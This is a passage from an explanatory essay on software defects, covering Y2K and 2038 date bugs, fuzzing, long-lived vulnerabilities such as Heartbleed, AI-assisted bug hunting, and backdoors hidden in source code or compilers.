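Windowing was bound to cause new failures. A *New Scientist* article that anorlunda quotes in *Could Lazy Y2K Fixes Still Haunt Us?* estimates that 80% of computers relied on it, with 2020 as the pivot. On 1 January 2020, parking meters in New York and dozens of other American cities began to reject credit cards. Sophos' *Is the Y2K bug alive after all* presents this as a notable example of a windowing failure, but the evidence is not conclusive. In NYC DOT's *DOT Issues Update on Credit Card Payment Outage at Municipal Parking Meters* (2020), the manufacturer blames an anti-fraud setting and doesn't mention windowing. Electricians had to reconfigure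 about 14,000 meters in New York alone.

Slashdot's *This Year's Y2K20 Bug Came Directly From 'A Lazy Fix'* (2020) lists two more cases, the wrestling game WWE 2K20 and Splunk, a program companies use to search their computers' records. Both were written after 1999, so their programmers must have reused old code or taken the same shortcut again. Splunk's *Timestamp recognition of dates with two-digit years fails beginning January 1, 2020* includes the faulty pattern, which accepted a two-digit year only if it began with 9, 0 or 1. The repair added 2, so a copy with no other repair will accept years up to 29 and should fail again on 1 January 2030.

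### The clock that runs out in 2038

Many computers store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. A signed 32-bit counter can go no higher than 2,147,483,647 (2^31 − 1), which it will reach at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later it will wrap round to −2,147,483,648, which represents a date in December 1901.

The remedy is a 64-bit counter, which will last for about 292 billion years. Most modern computers already use one. The Linux kernel has supported it on 32-bit processors since 2020, and Debian, a widely used version of Linux, adopted it for its 32-bit Arm editions in 2025. But programs compiled for the shorter counter need recompiling, which requires their source code, and files that store a time in four bytes need a new format.

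In 2000 the Senate committee predicted that 2038 would not cause widespread problems, partly because Y2K had made programmers aware of such dates. That may be right for computers that receive regular updates. Embedded devices are harder to predict. Many were safe in 2000 because they only counted elapsed time, but a device that counts seconds from 1970 can fail in 2038 even if it never displays a date. Engineers can test a device by setting its clock forward, as they did in the 1990s, but only if its owner knows it has a clock.

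## How does automated testing compare with reading the code?

Engineers could test for Year 2000 faults by moving a clock forward, because they knew which fault they were looking for. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs to make it fail, doesn't require that knowledge. Fuzzers have found tens of thousands of bugs in code that programmers had already read, but they mostly find failures that a computer can detect automatically, such as crashes.

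### Noise on a phone line

In the late 1980s, a computer scientist in Wisconsin was working from home over a phone line during a storm. The rain kept adding stray characters to the commands, and these surprisingly crashed programs, including basic Unix utilities that people used every day.

For *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) wrote a program called `fuzz` that produced up to 100,000 random characters. They fed its output to 88 utilities on several versions of Unix and recorded which ones crashed or stopped responding. On the six versions they tested fully, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities failed. One bug came from the same programming practice that had let the 1988 Internet worm into computers.

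The method required no knowledge of what each utility was for, so it could not detect wrong output. Miller and colleagues counted a test as a success if the utility finished normally, whatever it had printed.

### Keeping the inputs that reach new code

Random characters rarely get far into a program that expects a particular format. An image viewer, for example, rejects almost all of them within the first few bytes. Modern fuzzers therefore record which parts of the code each input reaches, and build on the inputs that reach something new. This is coverage-guided fuzzing. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), which made it popular, works roughly like this:

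```
put some sample inputs in a queue
repeat until someone stops the fuzzer:
    take the next input from the queue
    repeat many times:
        copy the input and change the copy at random
        run the program on the copy
        if the program crashes:            save the copy for a programmer
        otherwise, if coverage is new:     add the copy to the queue
```

AFL makes simple changes to the input, such as flipping a bit, adding a small number, or deleting a block. To measure coverage, it adds a few instructions at each branch point in the program to record each jump from one stretch of code to another and roughly how often it happens. A loop that runs twice instead of once counts as new coverage, but one that runs 48 times instead of 47 does not.

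*Technical Details*, the documentation for AFL's successor AFL++, reports a test on GNU patch, a program that applies a list of edits to a file. The fuzzer started with a text file that contained no edits.

| What the fuzzer kept | Stretches of code reached | Best input it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (blind fuzzing) | 228 | first four bytes of a list of edits |
| Inputs that reached new stretches of code | 855 | an almost valid list |
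| Inputs that made new jumps | 1,452 | a list with one edit |
| Inputs with new jumps or new jump counts (AFL) | 1,765 | a list with four edits |

The fuzzer had no description of the format. This is one small test by the tool's developers, but it explains why blind fuzzing is now uncommon.

### A four-byte check

Suppose a media player handles a sound file only if it begins with the letters RIFF, and the code that handles it has a bug:

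```
if (in[0] == 'R')
    if (in[1] == 'I')
        if (in[2] == 'F')
            if (in[3] == 'F')
                play_sound(in);      /* the bug is in here */
```

Each byte has 256 possible values, so about 1 in 256⁴ random inputs (1 in 4.3 billion) passes all four tests. At 1,000 inputs a second, a blind fuzzer would take about 50 days on average to find one.

With feedback, the fuzzer can find the bytes one at a time. It needs at most 256 tries to find the R, which makes the program run the second comparison. That is new coverage, so the fuzzer keeps the input and changes the next byte. All four bytes take at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, or about a second.

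The figure of 1,024 assumes that the fuzzer always changes the right byte and never repeats a value. If it picks bytes at random from a 1,000-byte file, it needs about a million tries, which still takes only 17 minutes.

The advantage disappears if the program compares all four bytes in a single instruction, because an input with three correct bytes then reaches no more code than one with none. AFL's *laf-intel instrumentation* describes how the compiler can split large comparisons into smaller ones to fix this. Splitting doesn't help with a checksum of the whole file, because a nearly correct file usually reaches no more code than a random one. Engineers often disable such checks before fuzzing.

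Many memory errors cause damage without crashing the program, so testers usually combine fuzzers with a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which makes the program crash as soon as it reads or writes memory it should not be using.

### Fuzzing the world's open-source software

Google's OSS-Fuzz service, whose test harnesses Anthropic and Theorem later turned into theorems, began in December 2016. Five months later it was running 10 trillion inputs a day on 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs, according to Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017), in *OSS-Fuzz*. By May 2025, the date of the latest totals in Google's *OSS-Fuzz* project description, it had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in 1,000 projects.

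The Linux kernel has its own fuzzer, syzkaller, which generates sequences of system calls instead of files. A service called syzbot runs it continuously on new versions of the kernel. Syzbot has reported more than 13,500 bugs since 2017, according to *Syzbot BoF (2025)* by Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues (2025).

Automated testing can still take a long time to find a particular bug. Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian (2024) calculated in *SyzRetrospector* that syzbot took more than 405 days on average to find one. Often the fuzzer could not reach the bug for much of that time, so faster computers would not have helped.

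A fuzzer reaches only the code that its harness calls, and people used to write every harness by hand. Google began using language models to write harnesses in 2023. The Hacker News (2024) reports that AI-written harnesses extended testing to 370,000 more lines of code in 272 projects and exposed 26 bugs, including one in OpenSSL that was probably about 20 years old.

### Why each new bug costs more than the last

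Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how many more bugs a fuzzer finds when it runs on more machines, using data from almost 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. Finding the same bugs twice as fast took twice as many machines. But finding each additional bug in the same time required multiplying the number of machines, for instance by two, instead of adding a fixed number.

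A simple model explains both results. If a random input triggers bug *i* with probability pᵢ, the number of bugs a fuzzer can expect to find in n inputs is:

```
S(n) = sum over all bugs of [ 1 - (1 - p_i)^n ]
```

If an input triggers a bug with probability p, finding the bug takes about 1/p inputs. Suppose a program has four bugs, which affect one input in a thousand, a million, a billion and a trillion. The first takes about a thousand inputs to find, and each of the others takes about a thousand times as many as the one before. Doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find each bug, but that is rarely enough to find the next one.

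Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has fuzzed its software on 25,000 machines for a month and stopped finding bugs. It then uses 2.5 million machines for another month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find another five in a month. This favors defenders who have enough machines to search first. Defenders who leave the easy bugs unfixed get no such protection, because an attacker can find those with far fewer machines.

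Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by compressing the time in recordings of ordinary fuzzing runs. This assumes that the machines cooperate perfectly, so real machines would need more computing power. Their result also applies only while the fuzzer and its setup stay the same, because a new harness or a better way of changing inputs can make a rare bug common.

### What a long run without failures supports

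A program may still have bugs even if a fuzzer has run on it for a week without causing a crash. Dijkstra made this point about testing in general in 1970. But engineers presumably learn something from such a run, and since 2018 Marcel Böhme and colleagues have tried to measure what they learn.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a method from ecologists, who estimate how many species they have missed in a forest from how many they have seen only once. For a fuzzer, a species can be a path through the program. If n inputs have been run and f₁ paths have occurred exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path is:

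```
U = f1 / n
```

The estimate works because an input picked at random from the n has an f₁/n chance of being the only one that took its path, and the next input is in almost the same position relative to all those before it. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the estimate while breaking German naval codes, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts.

Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to open images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred only once, so U was 447 / 63,600,000, or about 7 in a million. At that rate the fuzzer would find a new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours U had fallen to about 8 in 10 million, or one new path every 15 minutes. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths and had not caused a crash.

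This method counts an input that exposes a new bug as a new species, so U is an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new bug. But the limit applies only to inputs that this fuzzer could generate from its starting files, and only to errors that make the program crash. It also assumes that inputs arrive at random. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, and one who has read the code may be able to trigger a bug that affects only one random input in a trillion.

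The estimate also has a statistical problem. A coverage-guided fuzzer gets better at reaching rare code as its queue grows, so the chance of finding a particular bug rises during the run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that risk estimates designed for blind fuzzing are therefore much too low. An engineer who relied on them might stop the fuzzer orders of magnitude too early.

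Counting individual stretches of code instead of whole paths causes the opposite error. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program whose 100th run enters an unexplored region and reaches about a thousand new stretches at once. The number of stretches seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The formula divides this by the 100 runs and gives 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one stretch seen only once, which gives 3/100, or 0.03. In their tests, the typical error was a fifth as large as with the original formula.

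A long run without failures is good evidence that random damage to ordinary files won't often crash the program. It is much weaker evidence that the program can withstand a determined attacker, and almost no evidence that it does what its users want.

### What readers find and fuzzers miss

Fuzzers are good at finding bugs that readers are likely to overlook, such as those triggered by a length field that is slightly too large or a file that ends in the middle of a record. Readers tend to miss these because they consider the inputs the programmer had in mind, while a fuzzer tries millions of others. A fuzzer also produces an input that reproduces the failure, which avoids the kind of argument Coverity's customers had about whether its warnings were real bugs.

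However, a test can run faulty code without exposing the fault. For example, a harness that reads only once can run every line of the faulty chunk-reading function described earlier without a failure. Bugs that require a long sequence of actions, such as logging in, changing a setting and then cancelling an order, are also hard for a fuzzer to reach.

Logic errors are a more basic problem. If the score-sorting routine wrongly put the highest score first, it would not crash, so a fuzzer would have nothing to report. Engineers can sometimes add a test of correctness, as they did with Csmith and some OSS-Fuzz harnesses, but a program that follows a wrong specification will still pass.

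Few experiments have compared people who read code with people who test it. The best known is Victor Basili and Richard Selby's *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1987), in which 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students looked for faults in small programs. The professionals found more faults, and found them faster, by reading than by either of two testing methods. The students' results were less clear, and one group showed no difference among the methods. The testers wrote their own tests, though, and could not run millions of inputs. Reading also becomes much harder as programs grow, while a fuzzer's speed depends on how long the program takes to run.

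A closer match for fuzzing is symbolic execution, in which software analyses the code and calculates an input for each path. In *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017) ran their improved version of the fuzzer AFL on the same programs that KLEE's developers had used to test KLEE, a leading symbolic execution tool. KLEE was faster at finding six of the nine known errors. The fuzzer found five errors that KLEE had missed, and covered an average of 82% of the code, compared with 78% for KLEE. Using both tools worked better than using either alone.

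### AI systems that read and test

A language model can read code to find a likely mistake, then run a test to check whether the mistake is real. Google's Big Sleep, a joint project of its Project Zero security team and Google DeepMind, gives a model tools for browsing code, running scripts and using a debugger. In November 2024 the team announced that Big Sleep had found a vulnerability in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers. The model started from a recent change to the code and looked for similar mistakes nearby. One function was written for column numbers of zero or more, but SQLite uses −1 to refer to a row's identifier, so a query about the identifier made the function write just outside a list.

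Google's team then tried to find the same bug by fuzzing. They checked that the sample inputs contained the necessary keywords and ran AFL for 150 CPU-hours, but did not find it. The OSS-Fuzz harness could not have found it either, because it left out the part of SQLite that contained the bug. This is one example that Google chose to publish, but the comparison is unusually direct. By August 2025, Big Sleep had found 20 more vulnerabilities in open-source software.

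DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested the combination on a larger scale. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of open-source code without human help. DARPA reported these results for all the teams together:

| | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs that the organizers had planted (70) | 54 | 43 |
| Real bugs that the organizers had not known about | 18 | 11 |

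The average cost was about $152 per task, far less than a team of experts would cost, where a task meant analysing a codebase or a change to one. However, systems generally had to prove a bug by supplying an input that crashed a harness, so the contest measured how well they found bugs that fuzzing can confirm. It doesn't show how well they would have found logic errors. No team found all 54 planted bugs alone, so a buyer of one system should expect it to find fewer.

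Some of the entrants continued their work after the competition. FuzzingBrain, which grew out of one of the finalists, lists 62 bugs reported to open-source projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36. In July 2026 Google connected OSS-Fuzz to CodeMender, an AI agent that finds the cause of a crash and writes a patch. Kilian and Ingram (2026) say in *From Finding to Fixing* that Google's engineers still review each patch. They also defend ordinary fuzzing, because they say AI agents that only read code raise many false alarms and cost too much for most projects to run continuously. Google runs OSS-Fuzz and so has an interest in defending fuzzing, but a crash is still better evidence of a bug than a model's report based only on reading the code.

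Recent Linux releases give a rough idea of how many bugs remain after years of fuzzing, since syzbot had been testing the kernel continuously for about nine years. For several years, each release fixed about 500 vulnerabilities with a CVE number, the standard public identifier. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* (2026) reports a jump to roughly 1,200 in version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 in version 7.2, and attributes it to AI bug hunters. According to TechSpot (2026), one Chinese model, GLM-5.3, helped find more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in Linux and other open-source projects. The kernel's developers assign CVE numbers generously, so many of the kernel bugs are probably minor, and some will be in new code or in drivers that syzbot can't run.

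## Why do serious bugs survive years of expert scrutiny?

In a 1997 essay on how volunteers built Linux, the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He argued that a bug that baffles one person will look obvious to another, so a program that thousands of people can read should lose its bugs quickly.

Raymond was mostly describing bugs that users run into and report. A vulnerability usually causes no trouble until somebody exploits it, so nobody has a symptom to investigate. Researchers have since found that vulnerabilities in open-source programs typically last several years.

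### How long vulnerabilities last

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. They searched old versions of the code by hand to find when each of 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 had first appeared. Of these, 87 were already in the code at the start of that period, and half of those 87 took at least 2.6 more years to be found. The true median must be higher, because the study could not include vulnerabilities that nobody had found by 2005.

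Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, collected 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects. That was too many to trace by hand, so they estimated most ages from the version history of the code that each fix changed. They tested the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin was known. Estimates for individual vulnerabilities were often wrong by two years or more, but the errors largely cancelled out, so the average was off by about four months.

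| Project | Average lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium (the basis of Google Chrome) | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Firefox | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| OpenSSL | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| Tcpdump (a network monitoring tool) | 8.7 years | 8.9 years |
| All vulnerabilities in the 11 projects | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |

The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution. With an average of 4.1 years, the share still undiscovered after t years is e^(−t/4.1), which is about 9% after ten years. Under this distribution, the chance of discovery doesn't depend on age, so a vulnerability that has survived for ten years and one added last month both have about a one in five chance of being found in the next year.

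Ordinary bugs seem to surface sooner. Pebblebed, an investment firm, counted 125,183 bug fixes in Linux between 2005 and 2025 and found that half the bugs had lasted less than about eight months. The two studies used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Raymond's claim holds better for bugs that interfere with normal use.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is the encryption library that most secure websites relied on in the early 2010s. In 2011 Robin Seggelmann, a German doctoral student, contributed a "heartbeat" feature, which lets one computer check that its connection to another is still working. It sends a short message and states the message's length, and the other computer sends the same message back. In simplified form, the code did this:

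```
length = number stated in the request
reply  = new block of memory, length + 19 bytes long
copy length bytes of message from the request into the reply
send the reply
```

(The extra 19 bytes hold the message's type, its length and some padding.) The code never compared the stated length with the size of the message that had arrived. If an attacker sent the five letters `hello` and gave their length as 60,000, the server returned `hello` and almost 60,000 bytes of whatever came next in its memory. That could include other people's passwords or the server's private encryption key. The essential repair was one comparison:

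```
if length + 19 > size of the request received:  ignore the request
```

The published standard for heartbeats, which Seggelmann had helped write, already required this check. Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's main developers, reviewed the code, also failed to notice that the check was missing, and added the feature to OpenSSL on New Year's Eve 2011. It reached users in March 2012. By April 2014, about 17% of secure web servers were vulnerable.

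Two teams then found the bug within days of each other. Neel Mehta of Google was auditing OpenSSL's source code. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish company, were improving a security testing tool and tried it on their own servers. OpenSSL's developers announced the bug on 7 April 2014, 27 months after it had entered the code. OpenSSL's vulnerabilities lasted much longer on average, at seven years.

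Heartbleed was easy to find once somebody looked, but few people had. Millions relied on OpenSSL, yet it had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Companies that depended on it apparently assumed that someone else had checked it. Coverity's static analyser had examined OpenSSL but missed the bug because it did not treat the length in the incoming message as untrusted. The company later added a rule that treats a number as untrusted if the program reorders its bytes as network data requires.

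### What reviewers find in experiments

Reviewers also miss vulnerabilities in code they have read. In 2013 Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application that contained seven known vulnerabilities. On average the developers found about a third of them, and nobody found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not reliably better.

This result is compatible with Raymond's argument. If each reader independently has a one-in-three chance of noticing a vulnerability, the chance that ten readers all miss it is (2/3)^10, or less than 2%. But if each has only a one-in-a-hundred chance, ten readers will all miss it about 90% of the time, and it takes roughly 300 readers to have a 95% chance of finding it. Extra readers help even less if they share a mistaken belief, because their misses are then not independent.

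Serious bugs can also survive because reviewers weren't asked to look for them. In 2022, Larissa Braz and colleagues at the University of Zurich ran an online experiment in which 150 people reviewed a change to a program. Those asked to focus on security were about eight times as likely to find its vulnerability as those simply asked to review the code. Adding a security checklist brought no further improvement. Reviewers at work are usually checking other things, such as whether a new feature works, so their approval is weak evidence that the code is secure.

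A warning isn't always enough, though. In an earlier experiment by Braz and colleagues, 60 of 146 participants could not find a common kind of vulnerability even after being told it was there. Participants in an online study may take less care than they would with their own product, but the code they read was very short.

### When each part looks correct

Some vulnerabilities are hard to see because no single piece of code looks wrong. The program sudo lets permitted users of a Unix computer run commands as its administrator. One part of sudo put a backslash in front of special characters in a command, and another part later removed the backslashes. The second part relied on every backslash being followed by another character, which was true as long as the first part had run. A change in 2011 made it possible to run the second part without the first. If a user then supplied text that ended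 in a backslash, sudo read past the end of the text and wrote outside the memory reserved for it, which could give any user full control of the computer. The security company Qualys reported the bug in January 2021, almost ten years later. A reader could notice it only by comparing the conditions under which two distant functions ran.

Shellshock, a vulnerability in the command program Bash, had a different cause. From 1989, users could store a function in an environment variable, a named piece of text that one program passes to another. When Bash started, it read the function and also ran any commands that came after it. This was harmless at first, because the variables came from the user, who could run commands anyway. In the 1990s, web servers began to copy text from visitors' requests into environment variables, and some then started Bash. A stranger could now run commands on those servers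 by putting them in a request.

Stéphane Chazelas, a Unix specialist, found the Shellshock bug in Bash in September 2014, when the code was 25 years old. A reviewer in 1989 would have had little reason to call it a vulnerability. Later reviewers could have, but only if they questioned the assumption that environment variables came from someone trustworthy.

### The old bugs that AI models found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe giving the model a program with its source code and a short request to find a vulnerability. To spread out the search, they assigned each copy of the model a different file to concentrate on, starting with the files most likely to contain a vulnerability.

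The oldest bug it found had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, since 1998, the year Ozment and Schechter's study begins. When computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver reports which ranges of bytes have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. The code checked the end of each reported range but not the start. This seemed harmless because a range that starts too early just covers some bytes twice.

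A second mistake would crash the system if one report both removed the only gap in the list and added a new one. The reported range would have to start both below the gap and above every byte received so far. This looks impossible, but the positions are 32-bit numbers that wrap round, and OpenBSD compared them by subtraction. An attacker could satisfy both conditions by choosing a starting point about two billion away from the real data. Anyone on the internet could crash an OpenBSD machine this way. A reader who noticed only one of the two mistakes had a plausible reason to dismiss it.

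The model also found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and records which slice each block of the picture belongs to. It uses 65,535 to mean "no slice", which works because ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame. An attacker can make a frame with 65,536 slices, so a real slice gets the reserved number and FFmpeg writes outside its memory. According to MacStories' *Claude Mythos Preview Will Only Secure Part of the Internet*, automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. Carlini and colleagues consider this bug hard to exploit, so it is better evidence of what testers had overlooked than of danger to FFmpeg's users.

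Other bugs were about as old when they were found. *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a flaw that let any user of a Linux machine take it over in about five seconds. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports one that an attacker could exploit remotely.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mythos found 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in one version of Firefox. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them. The wider search of Firefox found a 20-year-old bug in code that transforms documents, a 15-year-old bug that depended on several distant parts of the browser, and a bug that fuzzers had missed for years because it appeared only when a table had more than 65,535 rows. Mozilla's engineers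 had been fuzzing and inspecting Firefox continuously, and outside researchers could earn rewards for reporting bugs.

### How people confirmed the bugs

At both organizations, the models had to produce an input that triggered each bug. AddressSanitizer, which stops a program when it misuses memory, then showed whether the error was real. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 bugs an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found in Firefox were genuine. But a genuine bug isn't always a vulnerability. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) says that only 22 of the 112 reports led to CVE numbers.

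Anthropic hired security experts to check Mythos's bug reports before it sent them to developers. The experts gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. Mozilla bases its ratings on the kind of error, and its engineers generally don't build a working attack to confirm them.

Other kinds of bugs are harder to confirm because AddressSanitizer can't detect them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, an account of a project to repair open-source software, says that AI models still produce many false positives. Engineers at the security company Trail of Bits therefore checked every report by hand.

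Mozilla said in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek that it had seen no bugs that "couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher". If that is right, earlier reviewers mostly missed these bugs for lack of time rather than ability. The run that found the OpenBSD bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, and all thousand runs together cost almost $20,000. Few projects could have paid an expert to examine every file that persistently. Raymond was probably right that most bugs are easy for someone to spot, but that person may never read the code.

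### Is the supply running out?

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a program at a constant rate, which would mean that fixing them hardly reduces the number left to find. Ozment and Schechter found that the rate fell in OpenBSD, where people reported 58 of the original vulnerabilities in the first half of the study period and 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people had found about two thirds of the original vulnerabilities. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, followed OpenBSD until 2020 and concluded that both OpenBSD and Firefox were becoming less vulnerable.

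A falling rate of bug discovery can mislead, as it did with Firefox. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, and 423 in April 2026. Existing methods had been finding few bugs, but many remained for a better method to find. Ozment and Schechter had warned that they couldn't measure how much effort or skill went into each discovery.

Any one version of a program has a finite number of defects, but recent searches have not come close to finding them all. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, calls the defects "finite" and argues that defenders can now find every one, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. Since then, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Cyber has found 81 more in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). OpenAI's *A thousand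 fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes a single run that confirmed 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel for $1.2 million. Each would let an ordinary user gain more control over the machine than they should have. OpenAI also found that stronger models discovered more vulnerabilities.

The overlap between separate searches gives a rough idea of how many bugs remain. If different searchers keep finding the same ones, few are probably left. About a third of the 948 Linux kernel bugs that OpenAI says its model found were already under public discussion (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*). The other two thirds were presumably new, even though people had been searching Linux with AI for months. Searchers tend to find the same easy bugs first, so the overlap probably leads to an underestimate of how many remain.

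Programmers also keep adding vulnerabilities. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google uses to check new code in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Between April and September 2026, the AI system Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities there and a fuzzer found 37, with some overlap. These tools catch many bugs soon after they appear, so fewer should survive as long as the OpenBSD bug did. But security repairs now take up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, compared with about 10% a year earlier (何, 2026, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*).

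Developers can sometimes remove a whole class of vulnerabilities without finding each one. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by altering the built-in templates that JavaScript objects share. Mozilla then made those templates impossible to change in the browser's most privileged part. Mozilla's logs from 2026 show that AI models tried this route many times and failed.

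## Can review find malicious code that was hidden on purpose?

Heartbleed and the old OpenBSD bug were accidents. An accidental bug may fall in code that reviewers check carefully, whereas someone planting a backdoor can choose code that they rarely check. The attacker can also run the defenders' analysers and fuzzers and rewrite the backdoor until none of them flags it. Statistics about accidental bugs are therefore little help in estimating how likely reviewers are to find a planted one.

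Reviewers can find malicious code that was hidden on purpose, but not reliably. Two well-documented attacks on Linux systems were discovered by means other than reading the code.

### Code that is easy to misread

Underhanded code looks innocent but does something malicious. Wheeler (2021), a specialist in open-source security, describes it as "easy to understand WRONGLY". It differs from the deliberately obscure code that some programmers write for fun, which is plainly hard to read.

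The Underhanded C Contest invited programmers to hide malicious behavior in code. *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) describes a task based on nuclear disarmament. Inspectors need a function that compares gamma-ray measurements of a warhead with a reference and reveals only whether they match. Entrants had to write one that generally worked properly but accepted a fake warhead under conditions a cheating country could arrange. Entries earned more points if they were short and readable, and if the bug could plausibly be passed off as a mistake.

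The winner, Linus Åkesson, needed only about 60 lines. Two files gave the same type name different meanings, so one part of the program stored each measurement in eight bytes and another read it back four bytes at a time. The final comparison therefore covered only half the measurements and hardly distinguished large values from small ones. A country could have replaced most of the plutonium with something else. Each part of the program looked correct by itself, as with the vulnerability in sudo.

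About a third of the 40 or more entries relied on the same trick, which used undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Most of these did not reach the shortlist, partly because experienced C programmers are wary of any division without a check for zero. The contest shows that skilled people can write convincing malicious code, but not how often reviewers would miss it, because the judges knew every entry was malicious.

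### Two lines in the Linux kernel

Wheeler (2020), in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, points out that the danger is real, citing a 2003 attack on the Linux kernel. At the time, developers kept the master copy of the kernel's source code in a system called BitKeeper and a duplicate in another system, CVS, for people who disliked BitKeeper. Every change to the master copy included a pointer to its approval record.

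On 5 November 2003 Larry McVoy, the founder of the company behind BitKeeper, noticed that a change in the duplicate had no such pointer. Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* reports that the change did not appear in the master copy. Somebody had apparently broken into the server and added two lines. The server's log falsely credited them to David Miller, a kernel developer (Linux Today's *Linux Kernel 'Back Door' Attempt*).

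The lines seemed to reject an invalid request from a program. In simplified form, they were:

```
if (the request has an odd combination of options && user = 0)
    return an error
```

In C, `user == 0` tests whether the program is running as user 0, the administrator. With a single equals sign, `user = 0` makes the program run as the administrator. Any program that made the unusual request would have gained full control of the machine.

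McVoy had looked at the lines without seeing this. When another developer explained it on the kernel mailing list the same day, McVoy replied, "Good eyes, I missed that" (quoted in Ladd, 2003, *Re: BK2CVS problem*). Reading the code exposed the backdoor, but only after a mismatch between two copies had drawn attention to two lines out of millions. Nobody has found out who wrote the two lines.

### How a compiler can hide a backdoor

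Even someone who reads every line of a program's source code can miss a backdoor, because the compiler may add one. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), which builds the argument in three steps.

He begins with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can contain any amount of extra material and reproduce that too.

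He then observes that the C compiler is itself written in C, so programmers use the existing compiler to build the next version. A binary can therefore pass on information that is no longer in the source code. Suppose programmers want the compiler to accept `\v` as a name for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. The existing compiler doesn't recognize `\v`, so they first write the number 11 in the new compiler's source code. After building and installing that version, they can replace the 11 with `\v`. The number is no longer in the source code, but every later compiler still translates `\v` to 11.

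The attack combines these two ideas. Thompson added a rule to the compiler that recognized the source code of the Unix login program and made the compiled version accept an extra password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this rule, so he added a second one that recognized the compiler's own source code and inserted both rules into the new binary. He could then build the compiler once and delete both rules from its source code.

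| Compiler's source code | Compiler used to build it | New compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean |
| Contains both rules | Clean | Backdoored |
| Clean | Backdoored | Backdoored |

Every later build repeats the last row. The source code of the login program and the compiler now contains no malicious code, but recompiling either one doesn't remove it from the compiled program. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

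Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described the idea ten years earlier, in a 1974 security evaluation for the US Air Force. Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs. Wheeler writes that nobody ever detected it, but *Trusting Trust*, a page of personal notes on the lecture, reports that somebody noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself. The attack is fragile because its rules must keep matching both programs as other people rewrite them.

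### Compiling the compiler twice

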